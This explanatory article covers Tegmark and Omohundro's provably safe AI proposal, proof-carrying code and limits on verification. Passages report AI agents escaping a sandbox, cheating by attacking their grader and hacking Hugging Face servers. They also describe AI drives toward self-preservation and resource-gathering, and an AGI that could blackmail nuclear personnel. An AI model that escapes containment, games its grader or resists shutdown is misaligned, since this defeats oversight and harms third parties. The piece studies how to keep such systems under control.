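# Provably safe systems: proof-carrying code, provably compliant hardware and provable contracts

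## The 2023 proposal and the concepts it uses

Provably safe AI is an approach to AI safety that relies on mathematical proof. Its supporters want computers and dangerous machines to act only after a small checking program has confirmed a proof that the action obeys rules set by people. They don't want to rely on training an AI system to behave well and hoping that testing has caught the exceptions. The best-known statement of the approach is Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems*, published in September 2023. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Steve Omohundro, a physicist and AI researcher, founded the company Beneficial AI Research. They want to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches and eventually surpasses the best humans in every field, and in their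 subtitle they call proof "the only path" to doing so.

Omohundro's interest in proof grew out of a concern about AI systems' goals. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and gather resources, unless its designers counteract the tendency. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, gives the example of a robot that picks actions by how much winning chess they lead to. It will rate being switched off very low, since it can't play chess while off, and it will value more computers and energy because they mean better chess. Omohundro thought it hopeless to use software barriers to stop such a system from rewriting itself. Omohundro's *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), posted in 2013 and published in a journal the next year, proposed building "provably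 safe but limited" systems first. The earliest would provably run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down in specified conditions. People would then use them to design stronger successors. Omohundro's *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) compares this to how ancient builders raised a stone arch over a wooden form and removed the form once the arch stood.

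In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), Omohundro called proof "the only path that appears to be open to us". Tegmark started from the problem of understanding how neural networks work internally. The programme of the AI conference IJCAI (2018) lists a Tegmark talk called "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence". According to an attendee's account in *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), its theme was that people can hardly trust or steer AI that they do not understand. The 2023 paper joins the two lines of work. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), Omohundro wanted systems to be motivated to obey as well as constrained by proof, because a system that wants to break a constraint will look for places where the mathematical model of the machine is wrong. The 2023 paper instead treats the AI as a full adversary and does not rely on its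 motives, so safety depends far more on the model being correct. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by a larger group that included Omohundro, counts the proposal among the central examples of a wider family of approaches.

### The basic concepts

A formal specification states, in a precise logical language, what a system must or must not do. A specification for a program that sorts numbers might require that, for every list the program receives, it returns a list in ascending order that contains exactly the same numbers. Without the requirement that the numbers be the same, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification.

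A proof is a chain of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, a short proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even. The numbers can be written as 2*m* and 2*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. This proof covers all of the infinitely many pairs of even numbers, whereas testing can check only finitely many.

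A proof checker is a small program that mechanically decides whether each step of a written proof follows the rules. Given the lines "it is raining", "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", it accepts the last line because the three fit a pattern on its list, whatever the words mean. If the last line were "the street is dry", it would reject the proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but checking one takes a single pass. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a language for writing formal mathematics. Tegmark (2023) gives the length as 350 lines in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, and Omohundro cites a 708-line version in *Regulating AGI*. Any of these is short enough for a careful person to read in full. The whole proposal depends on this, because nobody then has to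 trust the AI that wrote the proof. The logic and the checker do have to be sound, meaning that they never accept a proof of something false.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to guarantee what it appears to guarantee: the checker, the specification, the model of the machine and the underlying hardware. A forum post, *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, gives an example of a flaw in the trusted base. A program comes with a proof that it will switch itself off within a day, but when run, it exploits a bug in the operating system, rewrites itself and keeps running. The proof was valid, but the model of the machine left out the bug.

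An adversary model lists the powers that an attacker may have, and a security proof holds only against attackers limited to those powers. For example, a proof that nobody with hand tools can open a certain safe within ten minutes does not cover someone with a cutting torch. Omohundro cites a case in which two virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical computer) were supposed to be separate, but one could extract the other's secret decryption key from traces in the processor's cache. An adversary model that omits the shared cache does not cover this attack.

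A digital signature is data that shows who approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government standard, sets out how the signer makes it with a private key, which is a secret number, and how anyone can check it with the matching public key. Suppose a health agency signs a list of DNA sequences that laboratories may make. A machine that holds the agency's public key can confirm that the list is genuine, and the check fails if someone changes one letter of it. But anyone who steals the private key can sign any list they like. The signature shows that the agency approved the list, though the agency may have been wrong. A proof would show that the list has some stated property, whoever wrote it.

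### Five terms and how they stack

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal uses five kinds of object. In the table, a GPU is the type of processor that most large AI systems run on.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Hardware, software, a social system or a mixture that provably meets a formal specification | seL4, an operating-system kernel with formal proofs of its properties |
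| Proof-carrying code | Software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it satisfies a specification | A sorting program delivered with a proof that it really sorts |
| Provably compliant hardware | Hardware that provably meets a formal specification | A lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key; a GPU that cannot run code without a valid proof |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal rule before it lets an action happen | A chip that keeps a drone on the ground until it has checked a proof that the flight is safe |
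| Provable meta-contract | A provable contract that governs how people make or change other provable contracts | Voting rules for updating a contract |

The paper defines compliant hardware in its main text as hardware controlled by a provable contract, but elsewhere describes provable contracts as running on compliant hardware, which is circular. The definitions in the paper's summary table, used here, avoid this problem. In the table, compliant hardware is any hardware that provably meets its specification, and a provable contract is one use for it.

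The stack starts with a GPU that is proved to run only proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro write that this restriction works like a law of physics for the software above it. A program without a proof cannot run on the GPU, just as an engineer cannot build a perpetual motion machine. A program may consist of many subroutines, each with its own proof, and the proof of the whole program can build on those proofs.

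A provable contract controls the actions that software takes in the outside world. In Omohundro's later description, a participant submits a proposed action with a proof that it meets the contract's terms, and the contract carries out the action only if the proof checks. The idea generalises the "smart contracts" of blockchains, which are programs that move cryptocurrency when set conditions hold. Meta-contracts govern these contracts. One might fix a voting procedure, another might require every contract to obey local law, and the highest, according to the paper, might encode basic human values. A voting procedure is fairly easy to write in logic, but nobody has a comparable specification of human values.

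Proofs about the upper layers of a system provide little assurance if a lower layer is compromised. Omohundro takes this lesson from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson described a doctored compiler, the program that turns human-written source code into machine instructions. It inserted a back door into Unix and the same doctoring into new copies of the compiler, leaving no trace in any source code. Even a proof that every line of that source code was correct would not remove the back door. Omohundro proposes starting with proof checkers, which are simple enough for people to verify directly on any machine, and building trust in the more complex layers from there.

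### The three-step path

The plan has three steps. First, AI systems discover algorithms and knowledge through neural network training, largely as they do today. They then re-implement these as proof-carrying code. Finally, a global industry standard requires hardware and operating systems to run only code that carries proof that it meets its specifications, which become stricter as the risk grows.

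People keep control of the specifications and the proof-checker. As Tegmark and Omohundro write, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They also expect, and call this controversial, that the software people finally deploy will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, a neural network learns how to do a task, and conventional software with an attached proof carries it out. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) kept the same plan under the name "vericoding", which means having an AI system write both a program and the proof that it meets a given formal specification. Tegmark argued that if a scientist works out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people ask for the code and verify it rather than putting the scientist at the controls.

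The first and last steps seem to conflict. Training a neural network means running it long before anyone has proved anything about it, which hardware that runs only proof-carrying code would apparently forbid. A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, raised this problem soon after the paper appeared and outlined a possible solution. The proof could cover the training software instead, and show that no information about the new network can leave the training run except through the process that proves the network safe. The path needs some exemption of this kind, and it would have to be secure against the most capable networks at the stage when people know least about them.

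### A bioterrorist attack, stage by stage

To show how the parts work together, the paper borrows a story from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). An extremist group has tried for years to engineer a lethal virus but lacks the expertise. Then a biotechnology start-up's AI model leaks onto the internet. With its help, the group designs the virus, gets round the legal obstacles to buying raw materials, and learns to make the virus in quantity. The virus spreads unnoticed for months and kills millions. Tegmark and Omohundro's retelling adds a hired laboratory that synthesises the DNA, AI-controlled drones that disperse the virus, and social media bots that spread the group's message, each of which gives them a place to put a check.

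The design software would release a design only with a proof that it is safe for humans. If the group stripped that check out of a leaked copy, they would still need somewhere to run it, and the GPUs in data centres would execute only AI programs with a certificate of safety. Buying their own chips would not help, because chip factories would sell only GPUs with provable safety checks. If the group got hold of a design anyway, the DNA synthesiser at the hired laboratory would not operate without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off without one either. The propaganda would also stall, because accounts would need proof that a human was behind them.

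Attackers have to get past every check on their route, so one check that holds is enough to stop them. But some checks are much less solid than others. A machine can verify whether a program carries a valid proof, while "safe for humans", applied to a new molecule, does not yet have a formal specification. One commenter on the LessWrong review objected that nobody knows how to define even "virus" mathematically, let alone "terrorist" or "help". Omohundro replied that the first contracts would most likely be digitally checkable versions of rules that people already follow, such as the US government's rules for biohazard laboratories.

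Some of these checks can also be avoided. The original story does not mention drones. The group releases the virus in several chosen places, and a person carrying a vial would face no check. A rule for chip factories would not cover the GPUs that people already own, which could run the leaked model unchecked. The check on the synthesiser is therefore probably the most important one in this scenario, because a machine still has to make the virus from its design.

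### What to protect first

Nobody could install all of this at once, so Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. At present, military personnel carry out nuclear launch rules written in classified manuals, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail such people. Next come the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the factories' supply chains. In their plan, whoever controls the chips can also limit how fast the most advanced AI develops.

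This order is based on the size of the possible harm, and the easiest proofs are for other problems. The authors consider some specifications for ordinary cybersecurity to be within reach, such as one that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They want work on those to start immediately, without waiting for anyone to formalise "don't harm humans".

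## Why the authors say only proof can be trusted

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that proving every important system safe would be slow and expensive, but they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion out of a world economy of about $105 trillion a year. They argue that the expense is justified because nothing weaker than proof would protect against a superhuman attacker. Their argument has the following premises.

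1. A superhuman attacker will find any flaw that exists in a system, and a malicious one will exploit it.
2. Such an attacker can also manipulate people's beliefs and fake the evidence that a system is safe.
3. No intelligence, however great, can prove a false statement.
4. Proofs are hard to find but cheap to check.
5. People can therefore accept proofs from an AI system that they do not trust, provided they check them.
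6. If a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

If all six claims hold, any system without a proof has a flaw that someone will find, however much reassuring evidence there is. The claims about what proofs can do are the best supported. The claims about attackers and missing proofs need more qualification than the paper gives them.

### What AI attackers can do now

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI systems would come to match the best human hackers, and there is now direct evidence for this. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with fairly strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. No model had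 completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the model, because the institute had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start.

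An incident in July 2026 comes closer to what worries Tegmark and Omohundro. Kang and Kim (2026) report in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were doing hacking exercises in an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. The agents chained together several previously unknown flaws and escaped through the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers.

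AI attackers do find flaws that designers and testers have missed, but they are far from able to find every flaw. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's evaluation on real systems, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, far more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 34, but left 140 unsolved. Everyday attacks are also more conventional than the tests. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of them exploited a new kind of weakness.

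Some flaws should be impractical to exploit, however clever the attacker is. Anyone who guesses an encrypted file's 256-bit key can open it, but there are about 10^77 possible keys, and intelligence only helps if the cipher has some further weakness. Tegmark and Omohundro hold up the security proofs of modern cryptography as a model for their own field. These proofs generally assume that the attacker has limited computing power and show that a break would take more than the attacker has, usually on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

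### Why tests are weak evidence against an attacker

Testing works well when nobody is trying to beat the test. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) generated 2.2 million random short programs and found that about 1.6% would eventually perform a forbidden operation. Running each program for only 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running it for 128 steps missed none that Pérez-Acle could identify. However, anyone who knows that the test stops after 128 steps can write a program that first performs a forbidden operation on step 129.

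An attacker can also attack the test itself. Kang and Kim recount that in the July incident, most of the agents had already got the answer to their exercise by cheating, and the first thing they attacked was the grading system. A high score from that grader would have been worthless as evidence.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same reasoning to the main method AI companies used in 2023, adjusting a model's behaviour according to people's ratings of its answers. They cite a theoretical result that if training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. They conclude that passing safety evaluations is necessary but can't be sufficient. They seem right that evaluations can't provide a guarantee, but weaker evidence may still be useful, since a test that makes an attack take ten times as much effort will stop some attackers.

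### Finding a proof and checking one

A false statement has no proof in a sound logic, so no system can find one, however smart it is. For safety statements, Kang and Kim show that a weaker condition is enough: the theory used for the proof must not contradict itself. Suppose a theory proves that a program never breaks a rule, but on some input the program breaks it at step 1,000. Anyone could then run the program on that input for 1,000 steps, and the record of the run would amount to a proof, in the same theory, that the program does break the rule. The theory would have proved both a statement and its opposite.

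Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so people have to trust that the theory is consistent. But this is a single assumption shared by every proof in the theory, and logicians have studied it for a century. The program that checks the proofs also has to be correct, and real checkers have had bugs.

Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 8 × 10^169 strings of 100 symbols, and a blind search for a 100-symbol proof might have to try most of them. Metamath's short checker checks a proof of that length by reading it once.

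A standard way to shorten the search for a proof is to guess a useful halfway statement and prove each half separately. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that this replaces one search through 2^(2*n*) candidates with two searches through 2^*n* each. For *n* = 50, the number of candidates falls from about 10^30 to about 2 × 10^15. Guessing good halfway statements takes mathematical intuition, and they expect language models to help with that.

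Checking a proof takes so little work that, under the proposal, people can accept proofs even from AI systems that may be hostile. Mathematicians already work this way to some extent. In October 2026 OpenAI released about 700 manuscripts by an internal model, many with proofs written for the Lean language's proof checker. Readers can rely on a proof the checker accepts without knowing how the model found it, but they still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

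Kang and Kim observe that hacking has the same structure. Working attacks are hard to find but easy to confirm, since the attacker can run them. An attacker needs only one input that works, while a defender needs every input to fail. A list of failed attacks can't show that every input fails unless the list is complete, but a proof can cover all the inputs at once.

### The completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro's last and boldest step is to infer a flaw from the absence of a proof. They base it on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his better-known incompleteness theorems. A *model* of a list of axioms is any situation in which they are all true, and Gödel proved that any statement true in every model can be proved from the axioms.

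Suppose the axioms are that nobody is older than themselves, and that if A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C. Any group of people is a model of these axioms. The statement "if A is older than B, then B is not older than A" is true in every such group, and it has a short proof: if each were older than the other, A would be older than A. The statement "of any two people, one is older" is false in a group containing two people born at the same moment, so it has no proof, even though it is true in some other groups. The theorem implies that any statement without a proof fails in some model.

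For a computer, the axioms describe its possible starting states and the rules by which it moves from one state to the next. The statement to be proved is that it never reaches a forbidden state. If the statement has no proof, the theorem implies that there is a model of the axioms in which the computer reaches one. Tegmark and Omohundro take that model as a description of a successful attack.

This last inference fails for an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Suppose a program searches forever for a contradiction in some standard theory of mathematics and opens a safe if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the program never opens the safe, so no attack exists. But the theory can't prove that the safe stays shut, because that would require proving its own consistency. The completeness theorem does supply a model in which the safe opens, but only after a "number" of steps larger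 than any ordinary number, which is longer than any attacker can wait.

The paper mentions that real computers have only finitely many states because, if the axioms list every state and every possible move, only one machine fits them, and a violation in the model is a violation on that machine. Gödel's theorem is hardly necessary in this case. For example, two traffic lights at a crossing, each of which can be red, amber or green, have nine possible combinations. Starting from one green and one red, a sensible controller cycles through four of them and never reaches the combination in which both are green. Writing out the four moves proves it. In principle, someone could explore every reachable state of any finite machine in the same way and find either a proof or a violation.

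A machine with 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 letters of text, has 2^300 states. That is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary phone has billions of bits. Even for the 300-bit machine, a proof by enumeration would be too long for anyone to write down or read, although one exists if the machine is safe.

Sometimes a short proof exists too. Imagine a 300-bit counter that starts at zero, goes up by two at each step and returns to zero when it runs out of room. Suppose it must never show an odd number. Zero is even, and each step either adds two to an even number or returns to zero, so the counter is even in all 2^299 states it will visit. Programmers call such a property an *invariant*. It has to be true at the start, stay true after every possible step and rule out any violation of the requirement. Most large proofs about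 software are built from invariants.

But a safe system may not have an invariant that anyone can find. If a long search for a proof fails, the system may have a flaw, the proof may be too long, or the searchers may have given up too early. A failed search for an attack is just as ambiguous. The paper's claim that either a proof of safety or a flaw must exist is correct for finite machines, but attackers and defenders can use only what they find. The claim also applies only to the machine described by the axioms, which may differ from the physical device.

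### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing's work from 1936 rules out a procedure that takes any program with unlimited memory and reports whether it is safe without visiting every state. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. If a procedure always answered this correctly, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

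No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe, because such a checker would also solve the halting problem. If a program does nothing forbidden, adding a forbidden instruction at the end makes a new program that is unsafe exactly when the original stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result by proving that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

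In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains that this goes too far because Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Programmers can also write code with the proof in mind, avoiding constructions that are hard to analyse.

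Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs. CSER replied that engineers could build one that doesn't. AI agents now routinely write and run new code, so the assumption looks more realistic than it did in 2021. But under the 2023 proposal, each new program would need its own proof before the hardware would run it. The gatekeeper only checks the proof, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. It rejects any program that comes without a proof, including some that are safe.

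### The 2026 impossibility results

Pérez-Acle shows that if such a gatekeeper may approve a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time, it can't approve all the safe programs without also approving some unsafe ones. Confirming a violation is easier, because watching a program long enough will expose any forbidden act. But violations of confidentiality and responsiveness can't always be confirmed. If two copies of a program hold different secrets and one has published less than the other, the program may be leaking information, or that copy may just be slow.

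Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper will not approve. The program searches for evidence on which the gatekeeper would approve it, and does the forbidden thing if it finds any. A gatekeeper that never approves unsafe programs can't approve this one, so the program never finds such evidence and is safe. The program only needs to be slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code. Another of Pérez-Acle's example programs looks for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. To certify this program, the gatekeeper would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote.

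Even if programs have only finite memory, an AI far better than today's could not judge every program in practice. A program can run a checker on itself and, before its time is up, do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that is always right has to run for about as long as the program could. For programs with *m* bits of memory, this means on the order of 2^*m* steps in the worst case.

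These results describe the worst case, and ordinary programs are easier to check. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple test language, methods that never approve an unsafe program settled the safety question for 98.2%. Cruder methods reject a larger share of safe programs as programs grow. A rule that banned any machine containing the forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Pérez-Acle lists proof-carrying code among the mechanisms that remain possible, because it requires evidence and can reject some safe programs.

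Kang and Kim argue that better AI will not remove the limit. In the system they consider, a statistical model suggests attacks or proofs and a checker tests each one. If the system gives up after a set number of attempts, it will give up wrongly in infinitely many cases, however good the model is. A better model still finds more answers in the same number of attempts, and Tegmark and Omohundro are counting on that improvement.

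A third result is much weaker than it looks. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) measures the complexity of a string of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan shows that, above some threshold *n*, no fixed theory can prove the combined statement "this behaviour complies with the policy and its complexity exceeds *n*", and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviours of high complexity.

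The conclusion does not follow, because the theory fails to prove only the part about complexity, a limit known since the 1970s. Suppose the policy is that a string must have an even number of digits. A string of a million random digits is about as complex as a string of that length can be, but a verifier can check that it complies by counting the digits. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each behaviour to get round the limit, but the paper defines verification as the existence of a proof, so if the limit were real, it would apply to the attached proofs too.

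### How much of "the only path" survives

Tegmark and Omohundro write in their abstract that building provably safe systems is the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. Later they make a different claim, that it is likely the only way to avoid existential risk.

The claim about guarantees mostly holds, partly because it is close to true by definition. A guarantee against an attacker has to cover everything the attacker might do, and tests don't. The guarantee still depends on the trusted base, in which Kang and Kim also include the consistency of the underlying theory. A great many proofs share the same checker and theory, so scrutiny of these benefits all of them, but the match between the model and the deployed system has to be right for each system separately.

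The claim about existential risk depends on a much stronger premise, that attackers will break practically every important system without a proof soon enough to matter. Neither Gödel's theorem nor the evidence on AI hacking shows this. Most of the software in use has neither a known proof nor a known flaw. Better AI will shrink this group by finding more of both, but it is hard to say which it will find faster. The argument also depends on the attackers being malicious or under malicious control. Successful alignment would reduce their number, but a careful laboratory can't align other people's copies of its models. Tegmark and Omohundro reasonably point out that the weights of a Meta language model leaked within a week of its release to researchers, and that someone quickly turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", with the goal of destroying humanity.

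There is still a good argument for proving that systems are safe when their failure would be catastrophic, and for designing them so that a proof is feasible. Kang and Kim likewise conclude from the July breach that engineers should build the environment containing an AI agent so that it is proven safe before anyone switches the agent on. People have proved the operating-system kernel seL4 correct, but this took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on AI producing such proofs quickly and for far larger systems.

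## Proof-carrying code: how a machine checks a program from a stranger

Proof-carrying code began as a way to speed up operating systems. The kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, can read and change everything in the computer's memory. Some programs run much faster inside the kernel than outside it, but one bad instruction there can crash the machine or expose another user's data. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), the Carnegie Mellon computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed that the kernel accept such programs from anyone, provided that each one arrives with a proof that it is safe. Necula set out more of the theory in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Tegmark and Omohundro credit the idea to his 1998 doctoral thesis.

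### The exchange between sender and receiver

The sender writes the program and the receiver (here, the kernel) runs it. They go through five steps.

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It contains the method for computing a verification condition from a program, the axioms and rules that proofs may use, and a *precondition*, which describes the state of the machine when the program starts.
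2. The sender compiles the program into machine code, computes its verification condition, finds a proof of that formula, and sends the code and the proof together.
3. The receiver computes the verification condition again, from the machine code that actually arrived.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof is valid and that it proves exactly this formula.
5. The receiver runs the code directly on the processor, as often as it likes, with no further checks.

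Necula and Lee define "safe" using an imaginary processor. It behaves like the real one, except that it checks every memory access against the policy and stops if the policy forbids the access. A program is safe if it never triggers such a stop. A valid proof shows that all of these checks would succeed, so the real processor can skip them.

If someone changes the code on its way to the receiver, the receiver will almost always compute a different verification condition, which the old proof doesn't fit. If they change the proof, it will either contain a bad step or prove the wrong formula. Some changes, such as swapping two instructions that don't affect each other, may leave a proof that still fits, but then it proves that the altered program obeys the policy too.

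Such a change is harmless only as the policy defines harm. Suppose a program picks out a user's network traffic. An attacker could replace it with one that ignores all of that traffic, and attach a valid proof that the new program reads only what it is allowed to read. A digital signature would catch the swap, but it wouldn't show that the program is safe.

### A loop that adds up an array

Suppose the receiver has an array of *n* numbers in memory, at positions 0 to *n* − 1, and lets a stranger's program add them up. The policy is that the program may read those positions and no others. Write readable(*k*) for "the program may read position *k*". The precondition, R for short, is then:

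R: for every whole number *k*, if 0 ≤ *k* < *n*, then readable(*k*).

The program keeps a running total *s* and a current position *i*. The receiver can't trace the loop for every possible *n*, so the sender also supplies an invariant for the top of the loop, "R and *i* ≥ 0". The invariant repeats R because the receiver analyses the loop as if it were a separate program, with the invariant as its precondition.

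The receiver works backwards from the last line and writes down what must hold just before each instruction for the rest of the program to be safe. An instruction that reads position *i* adds the requirement readable(*i*). When an instruction changes a variable, the receiver replaces that variable with its new value in the requirements that follow, so "*i* ≥ 0" after "add 1 to *i*" becomes "*i* + 1 ≥ 0" before it. The invariant must hold each time the program reaches the top of the loop.

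| Line | Instruction | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set *s* to 0 | R and 0 ≥ 0 |
| 2 | Set *i* to 0 | R and 0 ≥ 0 |
| 3 | If *i* ≥ *n*, go to line 7 | If *i* < *n*, then readable(*i*) and R and *i* + 1 ≥ 0 |
| 4 | Add the number at position *i* to *s* | readable(*i*) and R and *i* + 1 ≥ 0 |
| 5 | Add 1 to *i* | R and *i* + 1 ≥ 0 |
| 6 | Go back to line 3 | R and *i* ≥ 0 |
| 7 | Return *s* | Nothing |

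The verification condition says that the precondition guarantees what line 1 needs, and that the invariant guarantees what line 3 needs. Written out, it consists of two formulas that must hold for all values of *n* and *i*:

- **Entry:** R ⇒ (R and 0 ≥ 0)
- **Loop:** (R and *i* ≥ 0) ⇒ (if *i* < *n*, then readable(*i*) and R and *i* + 1 ≥ 0)

The Entry formula is obvious. The proof of the Loop formula assumes R, *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*. Putting *i* in place of *k* in R gives readable(*i*). R is already assumed, and *i* + 1 ≥ 0 follows from *i* ≥ 0. A real proof file spells out each step and names the rule behind it. It must also show that *i* + 1 doesn't wrap round, as numbers on a chip do when they get too big. It can't here, because *i* is less than *n*, so *i* + 1 is at most *n*, which already fits.

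Suppose the programmer makes the common mistake of writing "if *i* > *n*" in line 3. With three numbers in the array, the program would read positions 0, 1 and 2 and then position 3, which might hold part of somebody's password. The receiver's Loop formula would now contain "if *i* ≤ *n*" instead of "if *i* < *n*". When *i* equals *n*, the formula requires readable(*n*), but R covers only the positions up to *n* − 1. The formula doesn't follow from the policy, so it has no proof. The sender could attach the proof from the correct program, but the checker would reject it because it proves a different formula.

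A sender might instead try to cheat with a false invariant, such as "R and 0 ≤ *i* < *n*", which implies readable(*i*). But the Entry formula would then require 0 < *n*, which is false for an empty array, and the Loop formula would require *i* + 1 < *n*, which is false at the last position. The receiver can therefore accept invariants as well as proofs from strangers.

All this concerns only what the program reads. A program that returns 42 without looking at the array obeys the policy perfectly.

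Necula's 1997 paper works through a similar loop that adds up a linked list. The policy concerns types, and the invariant is that one register still holds a list and another an integer. Such invariants are easier to find because a compiler already has the type information. Necula and Lee later built compilers that produced the machine code and its safety proof automatically.

### The packet-filter experiment

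A packet filter decides whether to pass each packet of data arriving from a network to a particular program. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards. A program that only jumps forwards has no loops, so it always finishes.

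| Packets that the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code and proof together | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and the checker was about five pages of C. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they call "admittedly a toy", sometimes couldn't finish a proof until a person added another fact about arithmetic. The receiver also has to accept each added fact as an axiom, and a false one could let an unsafe program through.

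Necula and Lee then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The BSD Packet Filter, the standard method at the time, interpreted each filter instruction by instruction, checking it as it ran. It was about 10 times slower than proof-carrying code. Proof-carrying filters were also about 25% faster than a rival method that inserts a check before each memory access. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the BSD filter, or roughly a second of traffic, and after 28,000 packets when compared with the inserted checks.

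They also tried one routine with a loop, a checksum calculation for packet headers. It had 39 instructions, its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, and it ran twice as fast as the kernel's own version. But they had to write the loop invariant by hand, and they regarded finding invariants as the main obstacle to automating the proofs. They warned that a proof can grow exponentially with the length of the program, although this hadn't happened in any of their examples.

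Their model of the processor leaves out the cache and instruction timing, because a complete model would have been very complicated and hard to trust. A proof under their policy would therefore not rule out an attack through a shared cache, like the one Omohundro cites.

### Shrinking the trusted base

The proof checker was tiny, but the receiver also had to trust the program that computed verification conditions and the rules about types and memory. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), the computer scientist Andrew Appel pointed out that these parts can be large. In one commercial system, the program that computed verification conditions had about 23,000 lines of C. A single mistake in it could make the formula so weak that even a valid proof would guarantee very little.

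Appel took these parts out of the trusted base. The receiver keeps a general-purpose logic, a definition in that logic of what each machine instruction does, and a definition of safety. The sender may still use types and verification conditions to find the proof, but has to prove that they are right, starting from the definition of the machine. In the array example, the sender would have to prove that the backwards calculation in the table guarantees safe reads. Appel and colleagues later got the whole trusted base, including the checker, below 2,700 lines. The proofs are much harder to construct, however. This put off most software developers when people had to do the work, but it is less of an obstacle if AI systems can do it.

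### What Linux does instead

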